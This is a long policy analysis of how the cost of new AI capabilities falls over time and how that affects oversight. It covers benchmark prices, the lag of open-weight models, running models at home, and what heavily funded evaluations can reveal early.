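The price of beating 87.5% fell about 390-fold in a year and about 2,400-fold in 14 months. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the 390-fold fall largely to running fewer attempts in parallel. Results for the cheaper setting support this explanation, since it had far fewer surplus attempts to cut and the price of beating its score of 75.7% fell only about 150-fold over the same 14 months. Much of the original $4,560 therefore paid for extra attempts to gain the last few points, which a better model could later gain without so many attempts. Some of the rise in scores may also come from training on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training set, and Vahdati and colleagues cannot tell how much such training raised later models' scores.

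Outside developers can also get results early by paying more. A harness from 2024 scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $29 a puzzle. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports 57.5% at $0.25 with an open-weight model, though under a different test procedure. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a harness that scored 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle when the next-best entries were at about 54%. Failed calls to the model probably inflated that price, since a run on the public puzzles cost half as much. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed that harness, scoring 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle.

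At the low end of the cost range, *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles at $0.0007 per puzzle. The model has only 150 million parameters and was trained specifically on puzzles of this kind. The cheapest setting of GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model, scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, or about $0.008 after OpenAI cut its price by 80% in July 2026. A narrow system can therefore be far cheaper to run than a general one, if someone makes the effort to build it.

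### The price of the best available model

The cost of record performance has also risen on other tests. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the three- to eighteenfold annual rise in their data to larger models and longer reasoning. The total cost of running a test stayed flat or rose even as tokens became cheaper.

This is good evidence that records are expensive, but a record-setting model may be only slightly better than one that costs much less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the company's index by one point over GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about a third as much to run. GPT-5.6 Luna, released with Sol, scored eight points lower than Sol and cost about a fifth as much per task.

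### Will the first human-level systems cost more than people?

Ord's 2025 essay applies the same reasoning to systems that match people at whole jobs. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which the developer can then use to run copies of the model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated there would be millions of copies. If such a system is also much cheaper than human labour, its developer can put all the copies to work at a profit and spend the profit on chips to run more.

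Inference scaling would weaken this effect. If a developer reaches human level by using 100 times more inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a company that expected to run a million copies could run 10,000. Each one might also cost more than the person it could replace. Ord thinks there could then be a period in which human-level systems exist, and researchers can study them or show them to political leaders, before they transform society. (He also argues that inference scaling undermines rules based on training computation.)

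Ord later looked for signs of this in data from METR, which measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he divided the cost of running a model on a task of that length by the number of hours. This gave an hourly rate that he could compare with a software engineer's $120.

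At their most economical task length, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). The hourly rate rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 an attempt. Half the attempts fail, so each success cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer.

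Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising along with time horizons. The evidence that the best models cost more than people is weaker. The chart he used covers few models, and he suspects that METR estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older model, which could make them several times too high.

In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to a related argument by Ord, that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, which every user then has to pay for. Denain largely agrees, since harder tasks often need more steps and the first model that can do them may be costly to use. But he objects that Ord compared models that were the best available when they came out, and so missed how cheaply later models do the same work. Denain expects the high cost to be short-lived, so he and Ord disagree mainly about how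 long a capability stays expensive, rather than whether it starts out expensive.

### Capabilities that were cheap on arrival

Theoretical physics has since provided a counterexample. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. One problem requires finding a paper on black holes in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four, and writing a program to solve them. Each answer is a number or set of numbers that is hard to guess. The AI agents had no hints but could search the web and run code.

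| Model | Solved, out of 50 | Total cost | Cost per correct answer | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 | 0.9 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 | 7.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 | 5.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 | 23.0 million |

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation in September 2026, the month before the paper came out. A day of an engineer's work at $120 an hour costs $960, about 400 times what Astra cost per physics problem. Astra used about 750,000 tokens per problem, nearly all of them input that it reread as it worked. The model with the best score also wrote the fewest tokens, while DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as many and solved about half the problems. In contrast, the o3 demonstration used 57 million tokens on each puzzle.

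Chandra and colleagues did not test the models that came before Astra, so an earlier one might already have been able to solve most of the problems, perhaps at a higher price. They ran each agent only once, and they cannot rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools to prepare their solutions. The problems call for known techniques rather than new ideas, and Chandra and colleagues expect more advanced problems to require more resources.

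Longer jobs cost more, though the sums are still modest. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research projects from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost a median of $15.24 per run and an average of $26.91. One run in twenty cost more than about $91.

ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them, is a mixed case, because scores rose sharply while the cost stayed roughly the same. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% for close to $20,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in ARC Prize's standard harness. In a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

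Astra still cost much more per game than human testers did. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra's $19,000 bill covered only part of the full benchmark, which was due to have a little over 150 games, so it must have cost more than $100 a game.

More reasoning made Astra cheaper to run in these games. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% in the standard harness at a cost of about $50,000, nearly twice what its best score cost. This is probably because a player who understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and every move costs money.

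### Why some new skills arrive at the usual price

Two models of the same size and design cost the same to run per token, even if one is much better than the other. If a new skill comes from better data or more training, and using it takes no more tokens than before, users get it at the price they already pay.

Developers can also turn the running cost of inference into a one-off training cost. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero. The system began with a network that suggested moves without looking ahead. DeepMind had it play 25,000 games using a search that called the network thousands of times, which made the system much stronger and much more expensive to run. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could play better without searching, and repeated the process with the improved network.

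Language-model developers can do something similar by training a model on the best results of long or repeated attempts. A capability may then have been expensive when it first appeared inside the company, even if its price is low at release, and outsiders usually have no way to find out.

It is unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to running costs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it improved models at mathematics and software without directly raising the cost of inference, which would explain why higher spending mattered less in those fields than in science. Ord and Denain both say that the gains from such training come largely from longer outputs. Both accounts can be right, because Gundlach and colleagues held the cost in dollars constant, and a fixed sum buys more tokens every year. A model that uses five times as many tokens costs no more to run if the price per token has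 fallen to a fifth of what it was.

### Time per task

A capability could also start out slow, which would limit its use regardless of cost. Unlike cost, the waiting time depends mainly on the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence, since separate attempts can run at the same time. The larger o3 run on ARC-AGI-1 used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long (13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3).

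A single line of reasoning cannot be split up in this way, because each token depends on the ones before it. Users can still pay more per token for faster answers, which the host can provide by serving fewer people at once on each machine or by spreading the model over more chips. Better software can also speed up the work. The harness that preserved Astra's reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 was 3.66 times faster overall and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

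Spending more money cannot speed up every task, because an agent may have to run a long simulation, and a laboratory experiment takes as long as the chemistry or biology requires. This may be one reason cheap models are not much quicker on long jobs. In *FrontierPhysics*, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 68 cents a run on average at its highest setting, about a fortieth of Astra's cost, but took 1.04 hours, compared with 1.73 for Astra.

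None of these systems was slow by human standards. Chandra and colleagues set an eight-hour limit on most physics problems, so nearly all of Astra's correct answers came within an expert's working day. In *FrontierPhysics*, 95% of its runs finished in under five and a half hours. Delays of minutes or hours matter in a timed chess match, or to an intruder trying to act before a defender responds, but they do little to hinder someone who can leave a computer running overnight. The first premise therefore depends mostly on cost.

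### Which capabilities start out expensive

The examples with a known human price differ enormously.

| New capability | Cost per attempt | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 at 87.5% (o3 preview, 2024) | $4,560 | About $5 |
| Software tasks of 1.5 hours at 50% (o3, 2025) | About $525, possibly much less | $180 |
| ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | Over $100 | About $18 |
| Physics calculations at 98% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | $2.33 | Up to about $960 |

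ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, so human labour is cheap and a model has to search at length for answers that people see quickly. Human labour costs more in physics because few people have the training, while the models have learned much of the literature and did almost as well without web access as with it. Ord's prediction therefore looks strongest for work that ordinary people find easy. The dangerous capabilities that most concern overseers are usually expert skills, which seem more likely to cost less than hiring a person from the start.

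A capability is most likely to start out expensive when a model succeeds only rarely, its answers are easy to check, and someone is willing to pay for the many failures. Finding flaws in software could meet all three conditions, since an attacker can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it and a single success may be worth a great deal. Someone who spends heavily could then have the capability well before ordinary users do. Advising a novice on a dangerous laboratory procedure is different, because the novice can't tell which of a hundred answers is right without doing the experiment. Extra attempts would add little, and the capability would more likely come with a newly trained model, at that model's usual price.

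## How long the interval from first demonstration to wide access lasts

The measured length of the expensive interval depends on which start and end dates are chosen. A developer's staff may first see a capability in an internal test. The developer may publish the result or release the model some months later, and outsiders may take longer still to discover what the model can do. The end date depends on the user. A large firm can pay for a capability well before a small group can, and a person who wants to run it on a home computer usually waits longest.

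The relevant start date depends on the overseer. A developer's own evaluators can begin work at the first internal success, while most others have to wait for publication. Counting from when outsiders discover a capability measures the time they have for oversight, but leaves out the earlier part of the period when the capability is expensive to run. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once a model is broadly available, possibly to malicious users too.

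### Calculating the interval

Suppose that a task has a certain cost when a system first does it, and that this cost then falls by the same factor every year. The time until a given user can afford it is

interval in years = ln(starting cost / affordable cost) / (annual log rate of decline)

where the annual log rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. At the average rate of 13-fold a year that Roodman and Bye report, the log rate is ln 13, or 2.56. A user who needs a tenfold fall waits 2.30 / 2.56 = 0.90 years, about 11 months. A hundredfold fall takes exactly twice as long, about 22 months.

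The cost of a new level of performance falls faster than this at first and more slowly later. Roodman and Bye's two rates, 66% a quarter at the start and 32% a quarter after two years, are 1.08 and 0.39 in logarithms. If the rate slows in a straight line between them, the total fall after q quarters is

ln(starting cost / current cost) = 1.08q − 0.043q²

This reaches ln 10 (a tenfold decline) after 2.4 quarters, or about 7 months, and ln 100 (a hundredfold decline) after 5.5 quarters, or about 16 months. The two longest waits in the slowing column below also assume that the decline continues at 32% a quarter after the second year.

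| Fall in cost needed | Constant 13-fold a year | Fast at first, then slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 22 months | 16 months |
| 1,000-fold | 32 months | 32 months |
| 10,000-fold | 43 months | 50 months |

A fast early fall in cost mainly helps users who could already nearly afford the capability. Users who need it to become a thousand times cheaper wait just as long whether or not the early fall is fast.

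The next table shows how much the length of the interval depends on the dates chosen. It uses the slowing pattern for a hypothetical task that costs $1,000 at publication. The developer's system first does the task four months before publication, and outsiders recognise its importance two months after.

| Months, counting from | Firm that can pay $100 | Small group that can pay $10 | Individual who can pay $1 |
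|---|---|---|---|
| Internal success | 11 | 20 | 36 |
| Publication | 7 | 16 | 32 |
| Discovery by outsiders | 5 | 14 | 30 |

For this one capability, the interval lasts from five months to three years, depending on when the count starts and which users are considered. Starting late hurts overseers most when they are worried about well-funded users, because the six months between internal success and outside discovery take up more than half of the interval for the firm but only a sixth of it for the individual.

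The price a user can afford per run also depends on how many runs they need. Someone with $10,000 could buy ten runs at $1,000 each on the first day, but would have to wait for the price to fall a hundredfold to buy a thousand. If the price falls 13-fold a year, each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds another 11 months to the wait. A high price therefore delays mass fraud much more than it delays a single attack on a valuable target.

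The interval depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, so a very high starting cost adds less time than one might expect. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, doubling the starting cost adds about three months.

The formula can be badly wrong for a single capability. OpenAI's o3 preview cost $4,560 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, about 900 times the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. Under both patterns, the cost would take about 32 months to fall to the human price. But 14 months later, a model with a higher score cost $1.88 per puzzle. An overseer who plans around the calculated interval should allow for the real one being less than half as long.

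### How algorithmic progress shortens the wait

If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 1.4-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add a gain of about threefold a year. The two gains multiply, so their logarithms are added in the formula's denominator. The last case below assumes that algorithms improve twice as fast, which is a ninefold gain a year (3 × 3 = 9).

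| Source of the fall in cost | Combined annual factor | Time for a 10-fold fall | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.4 | 6.8 years | 13.7 years |
| Chips, and algorithms at 3-fold a year | 4.2 | 19 months | 3.2 years |
| Chips, and algorithms at 9-fold a year | 12.6 | 11 months | 22 months |

If only chips improved, a capability would take about seven years to become ten times cheaper to run, which is long enough to pass and enforce a law in most countries. Algorithmic progress at its recent pace shortens that interval by more than five years. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would shorten it by another eight months, which is slightly less than half of what remains, because chips would still be improving at the old rate.

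The last case is close to the measured average of 13-fold a year, but the match is not evidence that algorithmic progress has already doubled. Falling markups also lower prices, and the 13-fold figure tracks the cheapest model at each level, which improves faster than good models in general.

### Who reaches a capability first

In an example about the cost of training a model, Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor, each with a fixed budget: a large investor that tries to build the most capable models, a company that spends a moderate amount, and an individual or small research group. At first, none of them can train a model with a certain dangerous capability.

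As chips and algorithms improve, a large investor is the first to afford enough performance to train a model with a dangerous capability, and so discovers it. After further improvement, a company with a smaller budget can train such a model too, and eventually so can an individual. This spread to smaller budgets is the access effect. The same improvements let the large investor train a model much more capable than its first dangerous one, which is the performance effect. By the time the individual can reproduce the original capability, the large investor may have found a second one that nobody else can reproduce.

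Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in a few places that governments can identify, which helps oversight. The delay before others follow can also be long if they have to train their own models. Suppose the first developer has a budget of $1 billion, a company has $10 million and an individual has $10,000, and training becomes 4.2 times cheaper each year. The formula then gives a delay of 3.2 years for the company and 8 years for the individual.

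Leading developers have increased their training budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite a cost of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the cost of training a model to a given capability falls 4.2-fold a year, that increase alone would add about two years to the time a follower with a fixed budget needs to catch up. Leaders also keep many of their best methods secret, so smaller developers do not get every improvement when the leaders do.

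However, a developer with a smaller budget can sometimes reach a capability first. Training DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold took roughly a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, which came out the same year. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear in large general models, but they note that some specialised biological models could be dangerous without being expensive to train. An overseer who monitored only the biggest budgets would miss these specialised models.

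The example also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper, because smaller actors can buy access to a leader's model, download it if the leader publishes it, or steal it. Delays of three or eight years are therefore upper limits that apply only when smaller actors can do none of these. For anyone who can buy access, the relevant cost is the price of running the model, which can fall within weeks.

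### From Astra to Sol in about ten weeks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 at a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By the end of the month, GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI's cheaper line, was one point behind and cost $0.72 per index task, compared with $3.26 for Astra (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). In mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

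That is a fall of almost sevenfold in about ten weeks. The slowing pattern, even with its fast start, gives a fall of only a little over twofold in that time. Most of the drop came from the lower price per token, since Sol's prices of $2 and $10 are a fifth of Astra's. The rest must come from using fewer tokens or from Sol's larger discount on input that it rereads. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

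OpenAI set all these prices, so the drop may partly reflect a premium that it charged for its best model and then gave up. Models with the same average on an index can also differ on particular tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol was one point behind Astra on the general index but two points behind on coding. Still, before the end of November, buyers could get Astra's overall level for a small fraction of its September price.

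The fall in price probably made little difference to who could use that level of performance, because almost anyone with a bank card could afford Astra at $3.26 a task on its first day. The lower price matters for running many tasks, since ten thousand would have cost $32,600 with Astra and would cost about $4,900 with GPT-6.2 Sol.

### When something other than cost limits use

Dangerous capabilities can be just as affordable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on computer attacks and published the costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $15.17 on tasks that both it and an open-weight rival solved every time. An attempt at a long simulated attack on a company's network cost about $85, and few criminals would find either sum an obstacle.

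A developer's control over its model can keep a capability from some users long after price has stopped being a barrier. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Secrecy can also limit access, since leading developers do not always release their most capable models. The developers of the poker program Pluribus, for example, kept it private.

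Cost therefore often does not limit the use of capabilities sold through a developer's own service. It is more likely to limit uses that need thousands of runs, and capabilities that only work with very large numbers of attempts.

Control over access can also end in a day if a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then copy them and run the model privately, without monitoring. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. People who previously couldn't get the capability at any price can then use it for the cost of running the model.

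The developer chooses when to publish a model's parameters. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For anyone who wanted to run the model privately, Z.ai's decision determined when the interval ended, and the cost of running the model played no part.

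Epoch AI later had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, the model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A small criminal group could easily pay that, though it would be a lot for a curious teenager.

### How far behind open-weight models are

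If the release of open-weight models can end the interval, its length depends on how soon they match the best closed models. Epoch AI measured this with an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025.

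"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the gap grew from four months to six. Six months is the better guide to when an open-weight model has probably caught up, since the four-month figure only indicates when it might have.

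The true gap may be wider than the index shows. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so it misses any delay between a developer's first internal success and the model's release.

AISI tested models on computer security, a capability that overseers worry about directly. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In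 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results for GLM-5.2. It found that the model was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capabilities and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in security skills. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, CAISI estimated an overall lag of about eight months.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Capability | Lag |
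|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short security tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
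| CAISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

All these lags fall between four and eight months, although the organisations used different tests. The lag seems longer for long tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but in the 32-step simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best model even when it was new. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also have no active defenders, so neither kind of test shows how a model would do against a well-protected company.

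Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the last row is not evidence that the gap in computer security has begun to widen. A lag of six or seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in security skills that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

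Prices also fell over these short lags. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. On another set of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost 45 times as much, at $12.50. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the actual costs may differ. People who waited for the open-weight version usually paid much less and got a model with fewer restrictions.

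### Running a model at home

A published model may be far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even with each parameter compressed to about half a byte, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of nearly 50 of the best consumer graphics cards. CAISI found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks on software. A firm or an organised group could rent enough hardware by the hour to run it. Individuals can pay a hosting company to run it for them, but then the host can see what they do.

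For people who want to run a model entirely on their own machine, the limit is memory. Epoch AI calculated in August 2025 what would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory that sold for under $2,500. The memory has to hold three things:

memory needed = parameters + stored results for the text so far + other software

With a text of 8,000 tokens, the last two take up almost 9 gigabytes. The remaining memory can hold about 40 billion parameters at half a byte each. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models below that size with the best models of any kind.

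| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on one card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74% the following July.

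This lag is probably an underestimate for the capabilities that matter most to overseers. Epoch AI itself warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, and the lag is longest on the one measure that relies on people's preferences instead of fixed questions. Long jobs also need more memory. If a reasoning model produces 20,000 tokens, the stored results grow to about 15 gigabytes, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. An agent working through a long attack would reach this limit sooner than a model answering exam questions. However, small models were improving faster than the frontier on the preference measure, at 125 rating points a year compared with 80.

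A more recent forecast is less optimistic about home use. In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, towards the end of 2027, an estimate he calls conservative. Since GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier, this would put home computers about two years behind, twice the longest lag that Epoch AI measured. The forecast is one practitioner's guess, so it deserves less weight than Epoch AI's measurements, but those are from 2025 and do not cover long jobs.

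These figures allow an estimate of the interval for one real capability, the level of computer security skill that Claude Opus 4.6 showed in February 2026.

| User | When the capability became available | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an account, subject to Anthropic's safeguards | February 2026 | 0 |
| A firm or group that can rent servers, without those safeguards | June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | 4 |
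| A person with one consumer graphics card | Late 2027, by Osman's forecast | About 22 |

If the 2025 lag of 6 to 12 months still applied, the person with the graphics card would wait only until sometime between August 2026 and February 2027.

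## What evaluators can learn while a capability is still expensive

If nobody outside the developer has noticed a new capability, overseers lose some of the time they have before it becomes cheap. Evaluators can notice it sooner by spending much more on each test than ordinary users spend on a task. Models often do better with a larger budget, and the same performance costs less later, so an expensive test today can show what many people will be able to afford in a year or two. Cottier warns in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that without such tests, large effects that are about to happen may be hard to foresee.

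### How many months of warning

The interval formula gives the warning time if the evaluator's budget replaces the starting cost and the user's budget replaces the affordable cost. An evaluator who spends $1,000 on a task that users attempt for $10 has a spending multiple of 100.

| Evaluator's spending, as a multiple of the user's | Warning if costs fall 13-fold a year | Warning if costs fall fast at first, then more slowly |
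|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 20 | 14 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 16 months |

The slowing pattern is probably the better guide, because expensive tests mostly reveal new levels of performance, and those get cheaper fastest.

Data on computer attacks allow a rough check of the table. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons for a success rate of 80%, where METR's figures use 50%. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. According to the table, 20 times the spending should give 10 to 14 months of warning. At the smaller limit, AISI had found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months, which agrees fairly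 well with the table. The comparison treats tokens as dollars, so it would be less accurate if later models had very different prices per token.

### What a test with a small budget misses

A test on a small budget understates what a well-funded user can do now and what people with less money may be able to do next year. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports an experiment with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released in or before November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier work so that long attempts would fit within the amount of text a model can handle at once.

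The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. The total increase could be enough to cross a threshold in a developer's safety policy.

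These budgets were large for testing, but an attempt at AISI cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. A test that stopped at 2 million tokens would therefore have understated what almost anyone with access to the model could do that same day.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. That number grew roughly as a power of the time a skilled person needs for the task, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person eight times as long therefore needs about four to eight times as many tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. No model completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

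Low token limits can also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend at the frontier was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI still uses the smaller limit for some comparisons, because without it models solve so many of the tasks that their time horizons can't be calculated. The smaller limit is sensible for ranking models, but it gives a poor estimate of what an attacker could do.

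McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), from AISI and two universities, ran similar tests in other fields for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave five sets of tasks to six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

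| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
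| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models vary widely around the two large averages, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

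Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Being able to try again added 25 points when the model knew whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. The 9-point gain may be an overestimate, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, and a user who could not recognise the right answer would do worse. Evaluators therefore need to give a model the feedback that the user they are worried about would have. An attacker testing exploits gets much better feedback than a novice in a laboratory.

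### When more spending gives no warning

By spending heavily, evaluators learn only what the current model can do with enough effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped improving on AISI's 32-step attack before it had used its 100 million tokens, apparently because it couldn't do the later steps. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed most of the steps. Spending ten times more on Sonnet 4.5 would probably have given evaluators little warning of what Mythos Preview could do seven months later.

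Some new capabilities come from better training, and evaluators cannot see them until the new model exists. This seems to be common. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones could not reliably solve, and by succeeding more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens on only four of the six sets of tasks in that analysis.

Extra computation improves results only up to a point. MIRI grouped models by the half-year in which they were released and found that scores in every group levelled off beyond some number of tokens, which was generally higher for later groups. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude of extra computation. If they stop after a thousandfold increase, warning time cannot exceed about 32 months.

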